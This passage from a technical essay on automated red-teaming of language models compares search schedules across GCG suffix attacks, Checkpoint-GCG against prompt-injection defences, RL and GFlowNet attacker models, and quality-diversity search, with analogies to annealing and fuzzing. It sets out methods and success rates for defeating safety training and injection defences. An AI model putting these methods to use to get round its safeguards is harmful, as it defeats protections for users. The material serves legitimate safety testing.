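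The proof uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a set of yes-or-no variables and k clauses, each listing three conditions, the task is to decide whether some assignment of the variables meets at least one condition in every clause. Wang and colleagues build a small network that takes the variables as inputs, computes a 1 for each clause that holds and a 0 for each that doesn't, and outputs minus the sum. The output reaches −k exactly when an assignment satisfies every clause, so anyone who could always minimize the output efficiently could also solve the puzzle.

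This is a worst-case result about networks built to encode puzzles. A model trained on text may be much easier to search. For example, GCG found failures for 99.5% of the requests on Vicuna. The theorem also concerns how running time grows with input length, so it can't be used to estimate the effort needed to find a 20-token suffix.

A tester can't attribute a null result to NP-hardness, because there may have been no failure to find. Continuation is also subject to the hardness result. Unless every problem in NP can be solved efficiently, every schedule must fail or take too long on some networks.

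### Checkpoints from a defence's own training

A second experiment avoids two weaknesses of the first. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) studies defences that train a model to ignore instructions hidden in the documents it processes. This training produces a series of checkpoints, from the undefended model to the defended one, so nobody has to weaken the model on the test requests. The paper's method, Checkpoint-GCG, attacks selected checkpoints in order, starting each attack from the suffix that succeeded on the previous checkpoint.

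They also ran plain GCG for as many total steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used on the same request. On a Llama-3 model with a defence called SecAlign, plain GCG succeeded on 6% of 50 requests with 500 steps and 12% with the matched budget, while Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 88%. On a defended Mistral model, the corresponding rates were 18%, 22% and 96%.

The matched run could stop early if its loss had not changed for 250 steps, so it may not have used its full budget. Restarts would have been a tougher comparison. The path search on Llama-3 took about 3,100 steps per request, enough for six ordinary GCG runs. If every run had a 6% chance of succeeding on every request, at least one of six runs would succeed on 31% of requests, still far below 88%.

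The difference was even larger for universal suffixes. With each method, Yang and colleagues optimized one suffix on ten requests and tested it on 198 others. On the same Llama-3 model, Checkpoint-GCG's suffix worked on 75.3% of them, while plain GCG's worked on none, even with the matched budget. A tester who had run only plain GCG could easily have concluded that the defence had no universal weakness.

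Yang and colleagues also varied the number of checkpoints along the path, in a test with 20 requests:

| Checkpoints attacked | Success rate | Average total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 102 | 100% | 3,077 |
| 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| 29 | 90% | 1,475 |
| 19 | 50% | 1,721 |
| 12 | 45% | 1,213 |
| 5 | 20% | 798 |

The search succeeded on 18 requests with 29 checkpoints but only 10 with 19. It took more steps with 19, so a smaller budget can't explain the drop. The likely cause is that the model changes too much between checkpoints for the suffix from one to be a useful start at the next. Once there are enough checkpoints to avoid this, adding more mostly adds computation. Cooling speed had a similar threshold in program synthesis.

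Yang and colleagues chose these checkpoints from the points where training was changing the model most, much as an adaptive cooling schedule slows down where the solution is reorganizing. By comparison, an evenly spaced set of 91 checkpoints needed about 4,000 steps and reached 95%.

The path can also be built without the model's training history. When Yang and colleagues blended the weights of the undefended and defended models in 51 proportions, the search succeeded on 18 of 20 requests, averaging about 1,200 steps. Developers can therefore run this kind of audit even if they haven't kept their checkpoints.

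### Which failures a path favours

A search that starts from a weakened model tends to find failures that already exist in that model and survive, perhaps in altered form, as the safety training takes effect. Safety training may also create failures that the weakened model lacks, for example by teaching the model to trust text in a certain format. Like the narrow dip in the blurred loss, these failures appear only after the search has settled elsewhere.

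Wang and colleagues found signs of this when they ran the test in reverse, taking suffixes that worked on 50 requests to the real model and trying them on the weakened checkpoints. On Vicuna, most suffixes still worked. On Llama-2 and Llama-3, they often failed, even though the checkpoints were supposed to be easier to attack. The weakened model's failures therefore do not include all of the real model's failures.

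The path search may still find those failures, because the suffix changes at every stage and may end up in a region that had no successful suffixes at the start. But starting from the easier problem doesn't help the search reach such a region.

In the prompt-injection experiment, Yang and colleagues measured how the suffix from each stage affected the final model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. Suffixes from later stages drew more attention away from the user's request and towards the injected instruction, although the search had optimized them only against intermediate checkpoints. Working through the sequence of checkpoints seems to strengthen one way of defeating the defence, and it may miss others.

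Success rates don't show whether the search missed other failures, because finding one failure per request is enough for a score of 100%. A tester can reduce the risk of missing some by also searching the real model directly, by weakening several copies on different data, and by carrying several dissimilar suffixes from one checkpoint to the next. If a tester runs only the path search and finds nothing, that is better evidence against failures inherited from the weakened model than against failures that the safety training introduced.

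## Keeping exploration alive when a language model writes the attacks

Simple filters can catch suffixes that look like gibberish, so many red-team programs use a second language model, the attacker, to write prompts in ordinary language. The target model answers each prompt, and a classifier scores how harmful the answer is. Reinforcement learning uses this score as a reward and adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely.

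A trained attacker can easily write thousands of prompts, but they are often nearly the same, a problem called mode collapse. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained an attacker against Gemma-2b-it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. About 98% of its prompts drew a harmful answer, but they were almost identical, and all of them failed on nine of the ten other models tested.

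### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

Reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward, which is each prompt's probability times its reward, summed over all prompts. Suppose a target has two failure modes, A with a reward of 1.0 and B with 0.9. An attacker that always uses A scores 1.0, while one that uses both equally scores 0.95, so the attacker loses reward by showing the tester a second failure mode. If both rewards were 1.0, every mixture of A and B would score 1.0, so finding B would still earn nothing extra.

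Even with equal rewards, training tends to favour whichever mode the attacker already uses more. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified attacker that chooses directly among outcomes. Under gradient ascent, the odds between outcomes i and j change at the rate

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Because p multiplies a, a common success grows faster than an equally good rare one.

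For example, suppose 2% of the attacker's prompts start in A, 1% start in B and 97% fail, and both modes have a reward of 1. By the time 99% of its prompts succeed, A has gone from twice as common as B to about 50 times as common. Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but in this example the drift slows as the attacker stops failing, because neither mode's reward is then much above average. By then, B has almost disappeared from the successful prompts.

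One test used a grid with four regions of equal reward. GRPO, a widely used training method, put most of its probability on one region, even with a bonus for randomness. Since the rewards were equal, this collapse came from the training process. Dividing each outcome's reward by its frequency in the current batch let GRPO find all four regions.

### The drift penalty as a temperature

The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally the attacker as it was before this training. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that plain reward maximization leads to collapse and that the penalty gives training a different goal. With a penalty of weight β, the attacker π maximizes

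J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) ln[π(x) / π_ref(x)]

where r(x) is the reward for prompt x and π_ref is the reference model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

The probabilities have to sum to 1, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative for each prompt to zero:

r(x) − β (ln[π(x) / π_ref(x)] + 1) − λ = 0

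Solving for π(x) gives

π(x) = π_ref(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Boltzmann distribution with reward in place of negative loss, β in place of temperature, and extra weight on prompts that the reference model already favours. A large β keeps the attacker close to the reference model. As β approaches zero, only the prompts with the highest reward remain.

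The odds between two modes are

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp[(r(A) − r(B))/β]

For rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 and equal reference probabilities, this gives:

| β | Odds of A to B | Chance that 1,000 prompts include B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | practically 100% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | practically 100% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 4% |

The last column assumes that every prompt belongs to A or B. Halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 turns a mode that the tester would almost certainly see into one that the tester would almost certainly miss. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as common in language-model training. At that value the odds would exceed 10⁴³ to 1.

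They also point out that β has no effect on the odds between modes with equal rewards. If a yes-or-no judge gives attacks A and B the same reward, and the reference model uses A a thousand times as often as B, the best attacker does too at any β, so cooling more slowly would not help.

When the rarer mode has the higher reward, the two are equally likely at

β = (difference in reward) / ln(ratio of reference probabilities)

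The formula is the same as the one for a wide basin and a deep one. In a small simulation, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the preferred mode changed between 0.15 and 0.10. A run that lowers β slowly could therefore favor one failure mode early and another late. To keep both, the tester has to save successful prompts throughout the run.

### Other settings that affect exploration

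An entropy bonus rewards the attacker for being random. If it has weight η, the best attacker becomes

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x)^(β/(β+η)) × exp[r(x)/(β+η)]

The entropy bonus raises the temperature to β + η and weakens the reference model's influence. With β and η both at 0.1, reference odds of 1,000 to 1 between equally rewarded modes shrink to about 32 to 1, whereas changing β alone would leave them at 1,000 to 1. But the bonus also makes gibberish more likely.

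The sampling temperature controls how often the attacker picks unlikely words. A higher temperature helps the attacker try new prompts, but doesn't change which prompts earn a reward. A novelty reward raises the score of prompts that differ from earlier ones. The tester can also change the target during the run so old attacks stop working.

All of these settings could follow a schedule, but in the main experiments researchers mostly kept the weights constant and changed the reward or the target.

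### Rewarding novelty

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) gave an attacker with 137 million parameters an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards. One reward penalizes word sequences that appeared in earlier prompts, measured by SelfBLEU. The other penalizes similarity in meaning, measured by cosine similarity between sentence embeddings.

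The weights were constant, but a prompt's reward still falls as the attacker repeats it. Suppose type A prompts earn 1.0 and have an average similarity of 0.6 to past prompts, while type B prompts earn 0.9 and have an average similarity of 0.3. With a novelty weight of 1, subtracting the similarity leaves A worth 0.4 and B worth 0.6, so the attacker has a reason to switch to B.

When the target's task was to continue film reviews, the method produced more varied prompts than plain reinforcement learning, and about the same share of them drew toxic answers. On two instruction-following models, it improved both variety and success.

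Hong and colleagues also varied the settings separately. A higher β made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no value matched the full method on both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 increased variety much less than the novelty rewards did. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. In these comparisons, most of the improvement came from the novelty rewards. Each run kept its weights constant, so the results can't show what a schedule would add. Hong and colleagues suggest adaptive weights as a future improvement.

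A novelty weight that is too high can reward prompts for being strange. For this reason, *CDE* (2025), a study of models trained to reason, caps its curiosity bonus at a fraction of the main reward.

The method also found 196 prompts that drew answers labeled toxic from Llama-2-7B-Chat, while 16 people who wrote 100 test prompts found none. But many of the published examples look like errors by the classifier that judged the answers. In one, the model answered a question about a pet by explaining that cats can't be friends with humans, and the classifier gave this a 99% probability of being toxic. A novelty reward can lead an attacker to find many different errors by the judge, which then look like many different failures of the target.

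Lee and colleagues tested a version of this method with a stricter classifier and found no successful prompts on Llama-2 or Gemma. When they trained their own attacker with an older hate-speech classifier, the attacker learned to write prompts that Llama-2 refused but the classifier still scored at 0.9 or higher.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues replaced reward maximization with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Their reward has the form

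R(x) = exp(s(x)/β) × π_ref(x)^(1/γ)

where s(x) is the average log-probability that the target's answer is toxic, and γ sets how much natural language matters. Training reduces the squared difference between ln π(x) + ln Z and ln R(x). If that difference is zero for every prompt, then π(x) = R(x)/Z.

With γ = 1, their usual setting, this is the same kind of distribution as the optimum under a drift penalty, but the attacker learns differently. About half of its training prompts come from a store of earlier attempts, so a success can keep influencing training after the attacker has stopped producing it. The other prompts are new, and the program samples some of them at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2.0. The temperature varies from batch to batch but does not fall over the run.

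Even so, only 11.6% of the GFlowNet's prompts succeeded on Gemma-2b-it. Lee and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the attacker on all the successful, natural-sounding prompts from the first stage, weighting each equally. The success rate rose to 85.2%, and 23% to 77% of the new attacker's prompts worked on each of the ten other models. When they timed the training on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the first stage took about 42 hours and the second took two.

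When the experiment was repeated with values of β from 0.01 to 1, the GFlowNet alone produced either varied prompts that seldom worked or effective prompts with little variety. Adding the second stage made the results depend much less on β. That stage gives a prompt that barely passed the threshold as much weight as the best one, so it matters less which prompts the attacker favored at the end of the first stage. Every run kept β constant, so the experiment shows that temperature matters but doesn't test whether lowering it gradually would help.

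GFlowNets can collapse too. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to noisy rewards and partly to the difficulty of estimating Z. Their version compares prompts in pairs so that Z cancels out, and it ignores some of the unreliable rewards.

### Retraining the target between rounds

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, kept β at 0.1 and made the target harder instead. Their attacker trains for 5,000 steps in total. After every 1,000 steps, the program does three things:

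1. It trains the target to refuse the successful prompts collected so far.
2. It resets the attacker to its starting weights.
3. It clears the store of past attempts that the attacker learns from, while keeping the successful prompts in a separate collection.

Like continuation, Active Attacks moves from an easy target to a harder one. But a checkpoint search adapts its existing suffix to each new defence, whereas Active Attacks closes off the failures it has found and searches for others.

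Yun and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary GFlowNet by training a target on one method's prompts and attacking it with the other's. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on Active Attacks prompts. The 31.28% figure is very uncertain because it is an average over three seeds with a standard deviation of about 26 points, but the averages over four target models were similar, at 28.1% and 0.2%. Both methods used the same number of reward queries, and retraining the target added only about 6% to the running time.

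The final attacker found its prompts against a retrained target, but most of them also worked on the original. Averaged over the four models, 89% succeeded there, compared with 97% of the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts.

The classifier and the reward formula stayed the same, so the gain came from the changes between rounds. Yun and colleagues did not test the harder target and the resets separately, so either or both could have produced it. A useful control would reset the attacker just as often but leave the target unchanged, which amounts to five restarts. If the restarts kept finding the same easy failures, the harder target would explain most of the gain.

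Retraining the target does not always keep an attacker's prompts varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together for 12 rounds without resetting the attacker. The reward was 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and the penalty weight and sampling temperature were constant. In three runs, the success rate of the attacker's first prompt rose from 0–4% to 58–85%, while the average distance between prompts written for the same request fell by 37–39%.

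This decline came late. In two runs, the distance first rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, so a tester who checked only the first few updates would have concluded that training made the attacks more varied.

Tava's result suggests that resets may matter, but the two experiments are hard to compare because Tava measured variety among prompts for a single request, while Yun and colleagues measured it across topics. Tava's defender also learned from at most 64 successful attacks per round, and no run used a frozen defender for comparison.

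### Keeping the best attack of each kind

Quality-diversity search avoids direct competition between different kinds of attack. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps prompts in a grid, with risk categories along one side and attack styles along the other. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that an iteration starts when the program picks a prompt from the grid and chooses a cell for the new one. A language model then rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, and the target answers it. A judge model compares the result with the cell's current prompt, and the better of the two stays in the cell.

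If failure modes A and B belong to different cells, B survives despite its lower reward, because the search compares rewards only within a cell. In each cell, the search works at zero temperature because it keeps only the attack with the highest reward.

Later versions changed what the grid contains. *RainbowPlus* (2025) criticizes the original for storing only one prompt per cell, which discards other good attacks of the same kind. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies instead of prompt text. *T-MAP* (2026) applies the approach to agents and uses a judge to check whether the sequence of tool calls achieved the harmful goal.

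*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) sorts attacks into 252 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and seven harm categories. Its success rate is the share of stored attacks that work. Each stored attack is the best one found for its cell, so the rate isn't comparable with the share of requests for which a search finds a failure.

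The grid is part of the objective, and the schedule is the rule for choosing which prompt to rewrite and which cell to fill next. A tester would measure the schedule's effect by changing only that rule and keeping the grid, judge and budget the same.

The main weakness of a fixed grid is that someone has to choose its categories in advance. Two unrelated failures can fall into the same cell, where one replaces the other. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts by the similarity of their text instead of using predefined categories. This assumes that similar texts exploit similar weaknesses.

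### Does distance between texts show different failures?

Most of these studies measure variety by word overlap or embedding distance, but neither reliably indicates the number of failure modes. Yun and colleagues found that attackers whose prompts had high embedding distances still generated prompts mostly about one kind of harm. In their published examples, the ordinary GFlowNet generated many differently worded requests for how to find out where someone lives.

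Tava's runs show the same problem with strategies. Two runs ended with similar embedding distances, 64% and 62% of the starting value. Presenting the request as fiction or a hypothetical accounted for 79% of successes in one run but 32% in the other, where three other strategies also had substantial shares.

Prompt length also affects the distance between prompts. Tava's longer prompts tended to be closer together even before training, and training made the prompts longer. Comparing prompts of similar length reduced the estimated loss of variety to between 28% and 32%.

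*PersonaTeaming* (2025) tries to isolate what made an attack work. It takes the embedding of each successful prompt, subtracts the embedding of the nearest unsuccessful one, and measures the distances between the resulting vectors. This removes much of the shared subject matter, but the result depends on which unsuccessful prompts the search tried.

Other studies measure diversity using categories. *ASPIRE* (2026) sorts confirmed failures by their consequence, the attack method and where the hostile text appeared. One of its measures is the Gini-Simpson index, the probability that two randomly chosen failures belong to different categories. Yun and colleagues' categorical distance is almost the same, but it includes a category for harmless prompts, so unsuccessful attacks can raise the score.

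Such an index measures how evenly the failures are spread, which is different from how many kinds the search found. Suppose one search finds four kinds of failure in shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, and another finds only two kinds in equal shares. The first has an index of 0.06 and the second 0.50. ASPIRE's other measure, normalized entropy, gives the same ranking, with values of 0.12 and 0.50 if there are four possible categories. A tester who wants to know which weaknesses exist should therefore also report the number of categories with at least one confirmed failure.

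Retraining the target gives more direct evidence. If the target learns to refuse one search's attacks but another search's attacks still work, the second search has found something the retraining didn't cover. Its attacks may exploit a separate weakness or the same weakness in different words, since a model can learn to refuse particular phrasings without losing the underlying weakness.

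## Testing whether the schedule changes which failures are found

A schedule can change how many requests a search breaks (finds a failure for) within its budget, which requests it breaks, and what kind of input breaks them. For example, two schedules might each break 40 of 100 requests but have only ten in common, or break the same 40 with different kinds of prompt.

Most red-team papers report only how many. Tan and colleagues give average success rates for T-GCG, and *Claudini* compares algorithms by average loss.

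*AutoPI* (2026) compared two whole attack strategies for prompt injection, with 529 attempts each against the same model. One kept refining a strong hand-written attack, and the other swept through 34 techniques. The refinement strategy broke 67.0% of the scenarios, compared with 42.9% for the sweep, but it succeeded with only 20 techniques, compared with 31 for the sweep. The strategies also had different starting points, so the schedule alone can't explain the difference.

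*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines which requests an attack succeeds on. It used PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites its prompt over several rounds, with three different sets of instructions for the attacker. On Mistral-7B, the three sets together succeeded on 19 to 28 percentage points more of the requests than the best single set. Part of this gain would appear even with identical instructions, because three runs together succeed on more requests than one. A test of schedules therefore needs repeated runs of the same schedule as a control.

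### Equally good solutions, found unequally often

Physicists have measured which solutions annealing finds. A spin glass can have many ground states, arrangements that share the lowest possible energy. In a small system, researchers can list them all and count how often annealing ends in each.

Moreno, Katzgraber and Hartmann, in *Finding Low-Temperature States with Parallel Tempering, Simulated Annealing and Simple Monte Carlo*, studied a spin glass with 64 ground states. They ran each search 100,000 times and counted how often it found each ground state. They measured unevenness as Q, the standard deviation of the 64 counts divided by their average. Chance alone would give a Q of about 0.025.

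| Search | Q with 1,000 steps per run | Q with 10,000 steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Parallel tempering | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Parallel tempering's unevenness fell by more than half when the length increased. The success rate doesn't show this change, because the number of runs that reached a ground state only went from 99,973 to 99,972.

The practical effect is small here. With a Q of 0.18, a ground state two standard deviations below average comes up about once in 100 runs instead of once in 64. A tester would need about 300 runs instead of 190 for a 95% chance of seeing it.

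Quantum annealing can be much more uneven. It replaces random thermal jumps with quantum fluctuations, which the schedule gradually removes. Matsuda, Nishimori and Katzgraber (2008), in *Ground-state statistics from annealing algorithms*, simulated a system of five spins with six ground states. A slow schedule never reached two of the six, while a faster one reached all six about equally often. Simulated annealing, by contrast, became more even as it slowed down. A slower schedule therefore doesn't always sample more evenly, and Matsuda and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right speed for quantum annealing in advance.

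In a system of 36 spins, quantum annealing almost never found some ground states, whatever the annealing time. It favoured ground states with many free spins, which can flip without changing the energy. Such a state has neighbours that are just as good, much like an input in a wide basin. The pattern did not hold in every system studied.

*Exponentially Biased Ground-State Sampling of Quantum Annealing Machines with Transverse-Field Driving Hamiltonians* (Mandrà, Zhu and Katzgraber, 2016) reports the same problem in a physical machine, the D-Wave 2X. In 100,000 readings for each problem, some ground states appeared more than 100 times as often as others. Two conventional algorithms found the same ground states almost equally often. Making the annealing time ten times longer barely reduced the machine's bias.

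They attribute the bias to the transverse field, the mechanism that moves the machine between arrangements. In the five-spin system, Matsuda and colleagues removed the bias by allowing direct moves between all arrangements, but the search then converged about ten times more slowly. However, *Uncertain fate of fair sampling in quantum annealing* (2018) gives several examples in which more complex moves did not remove the bias.

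The size of these effects doesn't carry over to language models, because prompt searches don't use quantum fluctuations, two prompts seldom have exactly the same loss, and nobody has a complete list of a model's failures. *Achieving fair sampling in quantum annealing* (2020) plots the probability of every ground state separately for two schedules and a range of annealing times, and a red-teamer could still do the same for every request.

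### What perfect annealing would find

Suppose a model has two equally bad failure modes. Mode A contains 1,000 strings and mode B contains one, and all 1,001 strings share the lowest loss. A perfect annealing run is equally likely to end at any of them, so it ends in B with probability 1/1,001. The number of independent runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing B at least once is

R = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/1,001) ≈ 3,000

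Perfect annealing is equally likely to return any string in the two failure modes. The larger mode has a thousand times as many strings, so each run is a thousand times as likely to end there. After 100 runs, the chance of having found the smaller mode is still below 10%. Slower cooling can't raise that chance, because the schedule is already perfect.

An imperfect schedule could do much better. Suppose many strings around B lead downhill to it, so a zero-temperature search ends in B from 10% of starting points and in A from the rest. Then 29 runs are enough for a 95% chance of finding B. If only one starting point in a million leads to B, the search needs about three million runs for the same chance.

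Every run of these searches ends in a failure, so they all have a success rate of 100% and differ only in which failure they find. Which failure a search finds depends on the size of each basin at zero temperature, and on the number of strings at the bottom of each basin with perfect annealing.

### Searches that find unusual solutions

Research on simple neural networks shows that a search can consistently find a kind of solution that is rare overall. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) examines the search for weights that let a one-layer network sort a set of random patterns correctly. Each of the network's N weights is either +1 or −1, so the search is over discrete options, as in prompt search.

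Nearly all solutions to this problem are isolated, meaning that the nearest other solution differs in a sizeable share of the weights. The time simulated annealing takes grows exponentially with N, but four simple algorithms solve large versions in time almost proportional to N.

To find out why, Baldassi and colleagues started from the solutions that these algorithms found and changed one weight at a time, keeping only changes that left every pattern correctly classified. They could move a long way from these solutions, whereas an isolated solution doesn't allow even one such change. The solutions lie in dense clusters, which are so rare that the standard calculation misses them. They also classify new patterns better than typical solutions do, so the search affects the kind of solution found as well as how long it takes to find one.

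Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, then designed an annealing method that looks for dense clusters. It runs several copies of the search and pulls them together. In its simplest form, a set of copies x₁, x₂, … around a common centre c has a probability proportional to

exp[−Σ L(xₐ)/T − γ Σ d(xₐ, c)]

where L is the loss, T the temperature, d the distance and γ the strength of the pull. The schedule lowers T and raises γ, so the copies start far apart and gradually gather. A narrow, isolated solution has no room for several copies, while a dense cluster does.

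With three copies, the number of iterations grew roughly as N^1.7, but it grew exponentially when the pull was switched off. For 6,401 weights, the fitted curves give about 400,000 iterations with the pull and three billion without it, and the researchers could not solve any of the ten test problems without it. Both versions had tuned schedules. The pull changes the objective as well as adding a schedule, so the experiment doesn't show what raising γ gradually contributed.

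*Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same mixture of isolated and clustered solutions when weights could take more than two values. These networks are still small, and the searches were for weights instead of prompts. The results don't estimate how many of a language model's failures are isolated.

A tester can check whether a schedule leads a prompt search to clustered or isolated failures. For each successful suffix, the program tests 100 variants, each with one token replaced at random. If 60% of the variants still work, the failure is clustered with others, and if none do, it is probably isolated. A clear difference between schedules on this measure would mean that they find different kinds of failure, even if their success rates are identical. The difference could also affect which defences work, since a small change to the prompt would stop an isolated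 failure but not a clustered one.

### An annealing schedule in software testing

Software testers use a similar kind of search, called fuzzing, to look for inputs that crash a program. A fuzzer makes random changes to stored inputs and keeps the new ones that reach new parts of the code. Böhme, Pham and colleagues, in *Directed Greybox Fuzzing*, added an annealing schedule to a fuzzer called AFL so that it would concentrate on chosen parts of the code, such as recent changes. Their version, AFLGo, uses the temperature

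T = 20^(−t/tₓ)

where t is the time so far and tₓ is the time at which the search should become nearly greedy. Each stored input has a distance d from the target code, scaled to run from 0 for the closest to 1 for the farthest. The program calculates

p = (1 − d) × (1 − T) + 0.5 × T

and multiplies the number of new inputs that AFL would normally make from the stored one by 2^(10p − 5).

At the start, T is 1 and p is 0.5 for every input, so AFLGo behaves like AFL. By time tₓ, T has fallen to 0.05, and the closest input gets about 27 times its normal share of the effort, while the farthest gets about 1/27.

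Böhme and colleagues tested both fuzzers on ten known bugs, with 20 runs of eight hours for each bug. AFLGo was faster on eight bugs, by up to 11 times, and slower on two. But both fuzzers reproduced each bug in at least two runs. The largest difference in reliability was on a bug that AFLGo reproduced in six runs and AFL in two, which could easily be chance. The experiment is good evidence that AFLGo finds bugs sooner, but weak evidence that it finds different ones. AFL also doesn't measure distance, so the two fuzzers differ in their objective as well as their schedule.

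A second comparison shows that tools with similar totals can reach different code. AFLGo reached 223 blocks of recently changed code that the existing tests had missed, and Katch, a tool that calculates inputs by logical analysis, reached 198. Both tools reached 139 of the same blocks. AFLGo alone reached 84 and Katch alone reached 59, so about half of the 282 blocks were reached by only one tool. The two methods are very different, but some of the difference in which blocks they reached may be random. To judge how much, we would need to know how many blocks two AFLGo runs have in common.

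AFLGo's advantage largely disappeared in a later test. In *LIBAFLGO*, Geretto, Jemmett and colleagues (2025) rebuilt its rules on LibAFL, a much faster modern fuzzer. They tested 40 combinations of a bug and a program for triggering it, with 16 runs of 24 hours each. LibAFL with AFLGo's rules was significantly faster than plain LibAFL in one case and slower in six. In three of those six, the fuzzers found the bug so quickly that a slightly longer set-up time accounted for the difference.

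They also rebuilt two later directed fuzzers, Hawkeye and DAFL, which measure distance differently. The share of runs that triggered two bugs in a PDF library varied widely:

| Search | First bug | Second bug |
|---|---|---|
| LibAFL, no target | 50% | 12% |
| AFLGo's rules | 50% | 6% |
| Hawkeye's rules | 56% | 44% |
| DAFL's rules | 100% | 0% |

DAFL's rules were the best for the first bug and the worst for the second. A general difference in speed can't produce this reversal. It comes mainly from the distance measure, which is part of the objective, so it shows that a search's design can change which failures are found within a day, but not that a cooling schedule can.

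### An overlap experiment

A red-team version of this test has to vary only the schedule and compare any difference with the ordinary variation between runs.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), a study of automated attacks on AI agents, shows how much results can vary between random seeds. It compared two ways of deciding whether the search had reached a new state, with five seeds for each. One averaged 1.8 findings per seed, with a standard deviation of 1.3. The other averaged 4.6, with a standard deviation of 6.0, and 16 of its 23 findings came from a single seed. The difference between the averages is about one standard error. The study suggests that averages settle after three or four seeds, but with this much variation, a tester would need nearly 40 seeds per setting for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

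An experiment with two schedules, A and B, could go as follows:

1. Choose a model and 100 requests of which a single run breaks between a fifth and four fifths. If every run breaks nearly all of them, the schedules have no room to differ.
2. Fix the objective, the allowed moves, the judge and the number of model calls. Draw 20 starting suffixes and use the same 20 for both schedules.
3. Tune both schedules on other requests, with the same number of trials for each.
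4. Run each schedule once from every starting suffix on all 100 requests, with a new random seed each time.
5. Test promising suffixes throughout each run, not just the final one. Record which requests fall and when.
6. Mix the successful prompts and answers from all runs and remove any sign of which schedule produced them. Have two people sort them into failure modes by rules fixed in advance, and report how often they agree.
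7. Count how many broken requests each pair of runs has in common.

In the fifth step, the time to success is unknown for any run that ends without one. Geretto and colleagues warn against recording the time limit in its place, which Böhme and colleagues did, because the average then depends on an arbitrary value. They recommend survival analysis, which treats the time to success as longer than the limit by an unknown amount.

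The sixth step is difficult when the suffixes are gibberish. In that case, the labellers can sort failures by the type of answer, and the program can add the result of the token-replacement test and the number of other requests on which each suffix works. Distance between texts is not a reliable substitute for these labels.

Comparing two schedules at GCG's usual budget would take about a billion candidate evaluations. A tester could start with shorter runs or fewer requests, but using fewer seeds would weaken the control.

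### How the result would look

Suppose each run of schedule A has an 80% chance of breaking each of 50 requests and never breaks the other 50. It breaks 40 on average, and two runs have 50 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32 in common. These invented averages show how four possible effects of switching to schedule B would look:

| What changes | Broken by B | Shared by two B runs | Shared by an A run and a B run | Failures in mode X, A and B |
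|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 32 | 32 | 75% and 75% |
| How many | 20 | 8 | 16 | 75% and 75% |
| Which requests | 40 | 32 | 16 | 75% and 75% |
| What kind | 40 | 32 | 32 | 75% and 25% |

In the second row, B has a 40% chance of breaking each of A's 50 requests. In the third, it has an 80% chance of breaking each of 25 of those requests and 25 others that A never breaks. In both rows, an A run and a B run break 16 of the same requests on average. The overlap between schedules therefore means little until we compare it with the overlap between seeds.

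One way to do this is to calculate

S = n_AB / √(n_AA × n_BB)

where n_AB is the average number of requests shared by an A run and a B run, and n_AA and n_BB are the averages for two runs of the same schedule. In the second row, S = 16/√(32 × 8) = 1. In the third, S = 16/√(32 × 32) = 0.5.

If a request has hit rate a under schedule A and b under schedule B, S is on average close to Σab/√(Σa² × Σb²). This equals 1 only if one set of hit rates is a multiple of the other, and 0 if the schedules never break the same request. Extra budget can also lower S slightly, because hit rates on easy requests level off near 100% while those on hard requests keep rising. If one schedule breaks far fewer requests, the tester should therefore give it more budget until the totals match, and then recalculate S.

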